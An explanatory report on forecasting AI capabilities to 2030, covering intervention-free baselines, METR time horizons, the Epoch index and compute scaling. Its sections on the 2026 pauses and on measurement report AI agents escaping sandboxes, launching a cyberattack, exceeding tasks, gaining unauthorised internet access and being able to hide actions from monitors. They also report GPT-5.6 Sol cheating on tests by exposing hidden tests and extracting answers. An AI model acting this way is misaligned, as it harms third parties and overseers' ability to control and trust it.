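# Forecasting AI Capabilities to 2030 and the Risks of a Course Without New Intervention

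## What is forecast, and what "no intervention" means

Forecasts of AI capabilities to 2030 estimate what AI systems will be able to do by then, how widely people will use them and what damage may follow. Government offices, research institutes, small forecasting groups and AI companies publish them. Some forecasters extend a measured trend, while others poll experts, build mathematical models of AI research or write contrasting scenarios for 2030. Many forecasts are conditional on nobody taking new steps to reduce the risks, and this condition may appear in the title or deep in an appendix. A course projected under this condition is an intervention-free trajectory. Forecasters differ, often without noticing, about which steps count as new.

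### From inputs to harm

A forecast may concern any stage from inputs to harm. The inputs are computing power, data, money and better algorithms. Developers turn these into capability, meaning what a system can do in tests. People then gain access to the system and use it, which leads to benefits and harms.

Four technical terms belong to the early part of the chain, and none of them measures how AI is used or what harm it causes. Compute is the chips and processing power used to build and run AI systems. Researchers count training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A scaling law is a fitted relation between a model's error and its compute, data and size. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human.

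That gap is easy to forget, because a forecast of one link tends to sound like a forecast of the next. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, keep three events apart: the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it; its arrival in widely used products; and the point where it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. Input levels, they add, do not uniquely determine capability either. (Language models wrote most of the report's prose, and the RAND team checked and revised it.)

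A correct forecast of a technology can give almost no information about when it will affect the economy. Electric power in American factories is an example. An engineer at the time could have correctly predicted that electric motors would work and that manufacturers would start buying them, and still have been decades off about when output would rise. Productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption.

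The lag for AI could be much shorter. Software spreads through the cloud, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and a capable enough system might help with its own deployment. But the lag still needs its own forecast. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, systems at or above human level in most economically valuable work) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

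Harm can also occur before a model is released, so a forecaster who counts only released products can miss it. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported for TIME that an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a system.

### Four baselines that readers treat as one

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 AI risks with 272 experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and may revise their own. One of the study's two scenarios is "business as usual". The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five stories about 2030 that policymakers can use to test their plans, all without UK government policy intervention. Analysts who extend a curve also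 rely on a baseline, though they seldom name it. In its August 2026 timelines update, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, said it had assumed progress "as fast as is technically feasible" when estimating its dates.

| Baseline | Stays fixed | Left out | May still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual (Saeri and colleagues) | Existing practices of organisations and governments | Additional mitigations specific to AI | Capability, adoption, markets, ordinary security and policing |
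| Scenarios for 2030 (Government Office for Science) | Nothing by rule; each story has its own settings | Policy intervention by the UK government | Other governments' policies, international standards, defensive AI, markets |
| Plain trend continuation | The past rate of growth | Anything that would bend the curve | Only the level, which moves along the fitted line |
| As fast as technically feasible (AI Futures Project) | No particular growth rate | Slowdowns for non-technical reasons | Compute, algorithms, the contribution of AI to its own research |

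The Delphi entry has the least precise boundary, although it looks the clearest. The experts first answered in September 2025, for the five years to September 2030, assuming that organisations and governments "continue their existing practices" and add no AI-specific mitigations. If a company already tightens its safeguards whenever a new model passes some danger threshold, it is unclear whether the next tightening is an existing practice or an additional mitigation. Similarly, a bank can keep improving its fraud department under business as usual, but the scenario arguably rules out a tool built specifically to catch AI-generated fraud. The definition also doesn't specify how AI capabilities will develop, so two experts could give the same probability of catastrophe while imagining systems with very different capabilities.

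Saeri and colleagues concede part of this. They deliberately kept the description of their other scenario, "pragmatic mitigations", short because a concrete figure, such as a percentage of GDP, might have anchored experts on a number they could not interpret. As a result, experts may have imagined different policy packages, which would add noise to any comparison between the scenarios.

The Government Office for Science left UK policy out of its scenarios so that UK officials could test their own ideas against them. Everyone else still acts. In one scenario, allied countries agree on shared safety standards after dangerous incidents, and the US government uses a range of policy tools to steer the leading companies. In another, an AI market correction in 2028 slows growth, while defensive AI generally keeps pace with attackers. The scenarios therefore do not depict a world without regulation.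 The document is inconsistent on this point, because it once puts "government interventions" as a whole out of scope. The Government Office for Science also gives no likelihoods, so the scenarios cannot serve as a forecast of what will happen if the UK government does nothing.

Extending a trend assumes that the next doublings will take as long as the last ones did. The Government Office for Science cites figures from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, showing that the length of software tasks that leading systems complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is about seven and a half doublings in 23 months, or one every three months. This rate already reflects the safety work, regulation, rivalry and investment of those 23 months, so extending it assumes that these influences continue at the same strength. It also leaves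 out events that are not interventions but could end the growth. Sarma and colleagues, whose own analysis mostly assumes that current growth persists, list a technical plateau, a shortage of compute, tight credit and public backlash alongside regulation.

The AI Futures baseline can run faster than the trend because the group's model allows for AI systems speeding up AI research. The baseline also leaves out slowdowns caused by people's reluctance to proceed. The group admits that it had been muddled about this. Its supplementary materials implied that it had adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, but it had not thought about them much, and some members were assuming the opposite. It settled on forecasting without such slowdowns because it considers this more informative than guessing how likely various degrees of slowdown are. This is a reasonable choice, but it means that the published dates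 are not the group's best guess of when things will happen, which would be later if there is a real chance that somebody slows things down.

Combining forecasts that use different baselines produces an estimate that neither group made. For example, a reader might attach the Delphi panel's probability of catastrophe to the AI Futures Project's date for some capability. The date assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The probability already reflects each expert's own view of how fast capability will grow. It also assumes no new safeguards, an assumption the AI Futures model does not need because it does not estimate harm.

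### Why the condition makes a forecast hard to check

Write H for some harm by 2030 and M for new measures against it. An intervention-free forecast is an estimate of P(H | no M), the probability of the harm if nobody takes the measures. The overall probability of the harm is a mixture:

P(H) = P(H | M) × P(M) + P(H | no M) × P(no M)

Suppose, for illustration, that the harm has a 20% chance of occurring without the measures and a 5% chance with them, and that the measures are 60% likely. Then P(H) is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.4, or 11%. If governments take the measures and the harm does not occur, the outcome does not show whether the 20% estimate was right, although critics will correctly point out that the predicted harm did not happen.

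Waiting for cases in which nobody acts is of limited help in testing a no-intervention forecast. People mostly leave alone the risks that look small, so those cases are a biased sample, and a single outcome is a very weak test of a 20% claim. Artificial general intelligence has not produced even one outcome, and Sarma and colleagues note that nobody can score forecasters on an event that has not occurred. They still recommend conditional forecasts, for the good reason that knowing an event has a 20% chance tells a decision-maker little about whether a given action would change that chance. Conditional forecasts are more useful for such decisions, but events will usually not show whether they were right.

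P(M) also depends on the forecast itself, because forecasts prompt action that changes the outcome. RAND's example of a self-fulfilling forecast is Moore's Law, the expectation that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at a steady pace. It began as an observation, but the semiconductor industry then used it as the baseline for its planning, and companies worked to keep pace with it for fear of falling behind. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of fast AI progress can likewise help fulfil itself by drawing in money and talent, or defeat itself by bringing on regulation. It can plausibly do both at once, and nobody knows in advance which effect is larger.

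The AI Futures Project is unusually open about wanting to change what it forecasts. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group stipulated this ten-year difference, and if governments followed the plan, no one would ever find out whether 2030 had been correct. On 10 November the group posted a timelines update whose title puts the "intelligence explosion" (a rapid feedback loop in AI research) in 2027. Eight days later it posted a proposal for slowing the leading developers down. If anyone with the power to do so adopts the proposal, the assumption of no new intervention behind the group's dates will no longer hold.

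Readers can partly check a conditional forecast as events unfold, as long as its condition roughly holds. The AI Futures Project has compared events with *AI 2027* and finds that progress has been about 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Such comparisons get harder once developers start stopping on purpose, because slower progress than forecast could then mean either that the forecast was too fast or that someone deliberately slowed development.

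### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, developers did begin to halt development on purpose. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in three months. The July halt followed the disclosure that OpenAI's own agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Heath reported that by mid-August the company was also moving resources towards safety.

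*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the September halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites had gone beyond what people had asked of them. A month later, the company said the halt was also triggered by a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Reuters account in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), dates the restart to 1 October. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and barred internet access.

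Incidents set off these pauses, against a background of pressure from lawmakers and technical experts and calls for a slowdown from the heads of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. Neither account names a forecast as the cause, so the case is a better example of visible accidents provoking reactions than of a prophecy defeating itself. It would be very odd for capability and harm to rise for five years without a response from anyone.

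Whether the September halt counts as intervention depends on the baseline. In the British scenarios, a decision inside an American company is part of the ordinary background, and the British government did nothing. On a trend line, the halt is probably a small fluctuation. It lasted less than a week after its announcement, and even if all progress had stopped for six days, the loss would be about a fifteenth of a doubling at the three-month pace. For the AI Futures Project, the answer depends on how literally one reads its wording. The group's example of a slowdown is government intervention, and the US government did not intervene. President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters that the US was not going to be "putting on brakes". Read literally, however, the wording would make the halt a slowdown, because a company that stops training when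 it could have continued is not going as fast as is technically feasible.

The Delphi baseline is the hardest to apply, and it helps to consider OpenAI's halts separately from what it did during them. OpenAI told reporters that it expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops, and a halt that a company plans to repeat is becoming an existing practice. Cutting training systems off from the internet, however, is plainly an additional AI-specific mitigation, and it came roughly a year after the panel first answered. On that reading, the business-as-usual condition had begun to fail by October 2026, and nobody in 2030 will be able to score the panel's probabilities against a world that met that condition.

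Withholding a finished model intervenes later than a training pause does. The capability already exists, but outsiders cannot use it, which protects the public from misuse by customers. It does not protect against a model that causes trouble while running inside the company, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It is uncertain how well the new safeguards address that problem. During a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times reported that the two organisations had not verified the fixes as of late October.

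## Extending measured trends in what AI systems can do

To extend a trend, a forecaster needs a quantity that keeps rising for years, and ordinary benchmarks rarely provide one. The best models eventually score near the maximum, and the saturated test no longer measures progress. Researchers then write a harder test, whose scores they cannot compare with the old ones. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, someone in 2013 could have used past results to guess at speech recognition scores for 2015, but not to foresee that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016. This cycle continues. When Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, introduced a benchmark covering chip design, law, biology and eight other fields, the best model scored 12%. That leaves plenty of room to improve, but nobody knows how that score compares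 with 90% on an older test.

METR avoids this problem by measuring difficulty in hours of human work. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one statistical scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most trend-based forecasts to 2030 rely on one of these two measures.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes METR's method, which uses 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the longest tasks, rewriting a trading tool to run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

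The team then paid skilled professionals to do most of these tasks and timed more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the completion times for its successful attempts, except for 21 tasks whose times the researchers had to estimate. The professionals knew the field but had never seen the particular project, so a task's length is roughly how long it would take a competent new contractor.

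Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each model the team fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on short tasks to near zero on long ones:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task, β is how steeply the success rate falls, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the success rate is 50%. A 12-hour horizon therefore means that the curve crosses 50% at tasks that take people 12 hours. It does not mean that the model works for 12 hours, or that it can do every shorter task. A summary on Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page wrongly describes the figure as the longest task a model can complete, but gives the correct method a few lines later.

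The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A fivefold gap implies a β of about 0.86 (with natural logarithms), which gives a success rate of about 36% on tasks twice as long as the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would complete 2-hour tasks 80% of the time. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the model would reach 95% reliability only on tasks of about 20 minutes or less, though Kwa and colleagues say they have too little data to measure horizons at such high success rates.

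Finally, the team fits a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon, plotted against its release date. A straight line on a log scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. For 2019 to 2025, the estimated doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The team trusts this slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks raises or lowers all the models' horizons together.

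### The series and its rival speeds

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. These estimates make up the middle of the table below. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The last two figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

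| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
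| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | mid-2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on scoring | |

In March METR corrected a modelling error that had inflated recent models' values by up to about a fifth, so the January figures are slightly high. The May value for Mythos Preview is a lower bound, because METR considers its task suite unreliable above 16 hours.

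METR's January update estimates that the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, using the old estimates for models too old to retest. The estimate is 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The old suite had given 165 and 109 days for those two periods, so part of the speed-up came from the change of tasks. On the new suite, estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

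The rest of the gap between 131 and 89 days comes from whether the trend includes a year of almost no growth. The first GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the version OpenAI released that November had one of 3.6, so by this measure there was almost no progress for most of 2023. Measuring from March 2023 to February 2026, when the horizon reached 12 hours, gives a doubling about every four and a half months. Starting a year later, when the horizon was still about 4 minutes, gives the three-month doubling time implied by the Government Office for Science's figures.

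On 20 November 2026, METR published a newer measurement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes a warning that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks far longer than those in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but performance on work that calls for judgement lags behind coding.

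### Carrying the line to 2030

If the horizon is 12 hours in early February 2026 and doubles every d days, it will be 12 × 2^(1790/d) hours at the end of 2030, 1,790 days later. Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours, and the table counts a working year at the same rate.

| Doubling time | Period behind the estimate | Horizon at the end of 2030 | In years of one person's work | Horizon passes one working month |
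|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019–2025 | 4,800 hours | 2.4 | April 2028 |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 156,000 hours | 78 | June 2027 |
| 89 days | since 2024 | 13.6 million hours | 6,800 | January 2027 |

The slowest and fastest of these rates differ by a factor of 2.3, but their results for 2030 differ by a factor of about 2,800. All three are reasonable fits to overlapping data from one organisation. Even the very wide interval around the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 covers only a factor of 12, so an error in the starting point changes a five-year forecast much less than an error in the rate.

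The dates in the last column agree much more closely, with all three rates reaching the one-month horizon within about 15 months of one another. Extending a trend is a tolerable way to estimate when systems will reach a threshold three or four doublings ahead, but it is close to useless for describing a system 10 or 20 doublings ahead.

Even the near-term dates are somewhat doubtful. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, more than a year later than the first row, although both use the same doubling time. The dates differ because Claude Opus 4.6 scored well above their trend line. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Within weeks, the February result of 12 hours covered a little over half of the doublings she had expected for the year. She doesn't take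 that figure literally, but she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

Time horizons stop being meaningful when they get extremely long. A task of 13.6 million hours would fill about 170 working lives, so nobody can time a person on it. Kwa and colleagues note that an artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite horizon, if its success rate no longer fell as tasks got longer. The trend line would then bend upward without limit. The trend could also flatten. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the recent pace partly to reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once that training takes up a sizable fraction of computing budgets.

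### What a thousandfold longer horizon means

At the 131-day rate, the horizon grows about 13,000-fold by the end of 2030, but this does not imply that AI systems will then be 13,000 times more capable. News reports regularly treat growth in the horizon as an equal growth in capability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), for example, presented METR's chart as showing that AI gets "twice as good" roughly every seven months.

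No single multiplier describes how much better a model gets when its time horizon grows. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds, by definition, at half of all one-hour tasks. If its horizon rises to 1,000 hours and its logistic curve keeps the same steepness, it succeeds at 99.7% of them. That is about twice the old success rate, and no improvement could more than double it. On 500-hour tasks the gain is far larger, because the old model would almost never have finished one.

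An agent's time horizon may also lengthen because it makes fewer mistakes, without gaining any new kind of skill. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) discusses METR's results, and its title suggests a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every hour of a task. Under this model, an agent with a half-life of one hour has a 50% chance of failing in any given hour, while an agent with a half-life of 1,000 hours has a chance of about 0.07%. The second agent is far more reliable, which matters a great deal commercially, but it might not be able to do any single hour's work that the first could not. The model is only a rough guide, because METR's fitted curves fall more gradually than it predicts.

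Equal proportional increases in task length do not correspond to equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated the relationship between difficulty and the time humans take from the data, rather than assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

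### How well the measure holds up

There is very little data on the longest tasks. Of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those. The Decoder reports that five tasks take 16 hours or longer. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the expanded suite "nearly saturated", so the measure designed to avoid the saturation of other benchmarks now has the same problem. METR's David Rein calls the newest values "extremely noisy" in Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact.

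Time-horizon estimates also depend on how cheating is scored. METR (2026) found in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In some attempts, the model concealed code in intermediate submissions to expose hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon is 11.3 hours under one treatment of such attempts and more than 270 hours under another, and METR considers none of the values a reliable measure. The gap amounts to four and a half doublings, or about 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. METR adds that the wording of its prompts may influence how much a model cheats.

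The human completion times behind every data point are less certain than the method assumes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense because an error that multiplies all the times by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope, whereas an error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler names one possible source of such an error that the public data cannot rule out, which is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. METR could check this from its own records. The analysis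 is a single blog post with code written almost entirely by AI, but its logic is sound.

The measured horizon depends even more on whose working times are used. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to both outside contractors and the people who maintain the code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The AI systems' results were consistent with the contractors' times. On that basis, a 12-hour horizon corresponds to about 40 minutes to two and a half hours of work for someone who already knows the project.

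Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the measure is almost useless for predicting whether AI will replace workers. METR's tasks are scored automatically and involve no other people, and they seldom limit resources or penalize mistakes. He also considers METR's group of human testers too small and too biased. Kwa and colleagues had anticipated the complaint about the tasks and rated their longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness". Models did worse on messier tasks but improved at about the same pace as on cleaner ones. This is decent evidence that the rate of improvement would be similar on slightly more realistic tasks. But all of these tasks were still scored automatically, so the result doesn't show whether the same is true of work that can't be.

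Rates also differ between sets of tasks, so a doubling time measured on software is not a general rate of AI progress. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own suite over the same recent period. They suspect that the difference is partly due to time estimates that were too short for the easiest repairs. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the approach to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, using a method that needs less detailed data, but many of those benchmarks have weaker data than the software suite. *BRIDGE* (2026), which tries to predict human completion times from the results of AI models, objects that such cross-domain estimates rest on strong assumptions about the tasks, and that these assumptions become fragile as benchmarks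 grow more varied and open-ended.

Since September 2026, data from inside AI companies have provided a tougher test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with AI systems' success on actual research work. At an 80% success rate, the systems handled tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Employees' familiarity with their own code may explain much of this gap. If they are 18 times faster than contractors, the unexplained gap at OpenAI is less than a factor of two, but if they are only 5 times faster, it is nearly a factor of seven.

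The same article claims that real-world horizons are also growing far more slowly than the benchmark trend, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, so their horizon must have more than doubled in seven months, which is at least the long-run benchmark pace. The article's claim covers a shorter period, June to October, and uses the stricter 80% success level, where growth may well have been slower. OpenAI estimates the task lengths itself, and success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved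 writing code for running finished models.

METR has begun to test work that is hard to grade automatically. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated. The November update included a task that required models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results may be more informative for a forecast of AI research in 2030, because choosing what to investigate is a large part of research and no one has yet measured it on a time scale.

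### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index needs no human timings. It relies on the fact that models have usually taken several benchmarks and that the sets overlap. If model A beats model B on an easy test, and model B beats model C on a hard one, a statistical model can place all three models and both tests on one scale. The standard tool is item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams in which different pupils answer different questions. In its usual form,

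expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

where C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. An algorithm searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

METR's equation has the same form as Epoch's, with log h in place of C and log t in place of D. METR measures difficulty by how long humans take, whereas Epoch infers it from how models perform. Epoch can therefore use any benchmark with enough results, but its unit has no everyday meaning. Its zero point is also arbitrary, because adding 100 to every C and D would leave all the predicted scores unchanged.

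The formula also shows what happens when a benchmark saturates. Suppose a is 0.1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and ten more points of capability raise its score to 73%. A model 40 points above the difficulty scores 98.2%, and one 50 points above scores 99.3%, a difference that a few faulty test questions could hide. The saturated benchmark still shows that both models are strong, but measuring the difference between them requires harder benchmarks. The index can keep rising as long as new tests are added and enough models take both the old and the new ones.

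Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023. Epoch's September 2026 analysis finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, in a nearly straight line. At that rate, the leading model would score about 227 by the end of 2030, and the gain from Astra would be about 1.5 times the gain from GPT-4 to Astra.

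The projection supports little beyond that comparison. It suggests that today's benchmarks will be saturated well before 2030, since a model 60 points stronger would score near the maximum on nearly every test that now separates the leading models. Forecasters cannot use it to predict which jobs such a system could do, because nobody has yet written tests that would establish what a model scoring 227 can do. The overall index also averages skills that advance separately. Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. The six points between Astra's two scores equal about five months of growth in the overall index.

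### Whether progress is speeding up

Linear growth in Epoch's index is compatible with exponential growth in the time horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that about five index points go with one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the index's growth of 14 points a year corresponds to 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's rate since 2023. Some agreement is expected because the rule comes from the same models that METR tested. Still, the fastest of METR's rates, a doubling every 89 days, would require more than 20 points a year and looks like an outlier.

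Both measures show faster growth since about 2024, but they differ on how much faster. Epoch finds that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024, while METR's doubling time since 2024 is less than half its long-run value. One possible explanation for the difference is Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch, the range in which longer tasks are barely harder. According to Timothy B. Lee, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, reached about 40. Models therefore crossed the flat stretch just when the horizon seemed to start growing faster, so some of the acceleration may come from how the horizon is measured.

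The flat stretch probably does not explain all of the extra speed. After it, the horizon still doubled about every 102 days, from 40 minutes for o1 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. But the case for the faster rate depends heavily on the Opus 4.6 measurement, which is very uncertain. If the true value is 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time becomes about 140 days and most of the extra speed disappears.

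A further dispute concerns the period since October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a METR report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic's internal version of the index. Scores for the company's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's overall judgement of the speed-up is slightly wider, between 1.3 and 3 times. Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version. Models of AI research feedback deal with the causes.

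Epoch's trend line for public models shows no such bend. Both findings can be true, because one company can speed up while catching up with its rivals, and because Anthropic's series includes three unreleased models stronger than anything the public has seen. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old rate, but argues that the internal models rule this out. The two readings lead to very different forecasts for 2030. On a scale like Epoch's, a one-off jump of ten points would add only those ten points by the end of the decade, whereas a lasting doubling of a 14-point annual rate would add about 60.

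## Whether computing power, data and money can keep growing until 2030

Some forecasters first estimate how much compute, electricity, data and money developers will have in 2030, and then what AI capabilities those inputs will produce. Inputs are easier to project than capabilities because companies have to order chips and build data centres years ahead. Epoch AI produced most of the public estimates, so two figures may agree only because they rest on the same data.

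### What more compute buys

In a scaling law, a model's error falls as a power of the compute used to train it:

L(C) = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and C is the training compute. L₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate A and α from experiments, and α is small. If α is 0.1, halving the removable error takes 2^(1/0.1), or 1,024, times the compute, and a 10% cut takes 2.9 times. If α is 0.05, halving the error takes about a million times the compute. Each further halving multiplies the required compute by the same factor, so steady improvement needs exponential growth in compute. Developers have supplied that growth so far. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

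A developer also has to split compute between a bigger model and more data. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token, so compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens. A developer who follows the Chinchilla scaling laws, a widely used set of fits, increases parameters and tokens in proportion, so training on thirty times the data means using thirty times the parameters and 900 times the compute.

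Lower error does not determine which abilities a model gains, because L is an average over all kinds of text. The same fall in L could come from better chemistry or better punctuation. Many useful tasks also require a long run of correct steps, so a modest improvement on each step can greatly raise the success rate. If a model's reliability on each step of a 20-step task rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate rises from 1% to 36%. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, acknowledges that when models still score at chance on a test, nobody can say how much more compute they need to start improving. Once they do start, further scaling usually helps in a predictable way. Even then, differences in training compute account for just under half of the variation in models' scores on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions.

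### Effective compute and the dispute over algorithms

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same error with less training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. From the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, it would grow by a factor of 5⁴ × 3⁴, or about 51,000.

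The result depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Estimates range from about 3 to about 60 times a year, and at 60 the same projection gives 8 billion instead of 51,000, with no extra chips.

Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. The low estimates concern the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of error. The high ones concern how fast other developers can match a capability that a leading model already has. Those developers can train small models on the leading model's answers, a shortcut its own developer does not have, so the catch-up rate overstates how fast the frontier moves. Other figures concern the cost of running a finished model. Epoch AI has estimated that this cost falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

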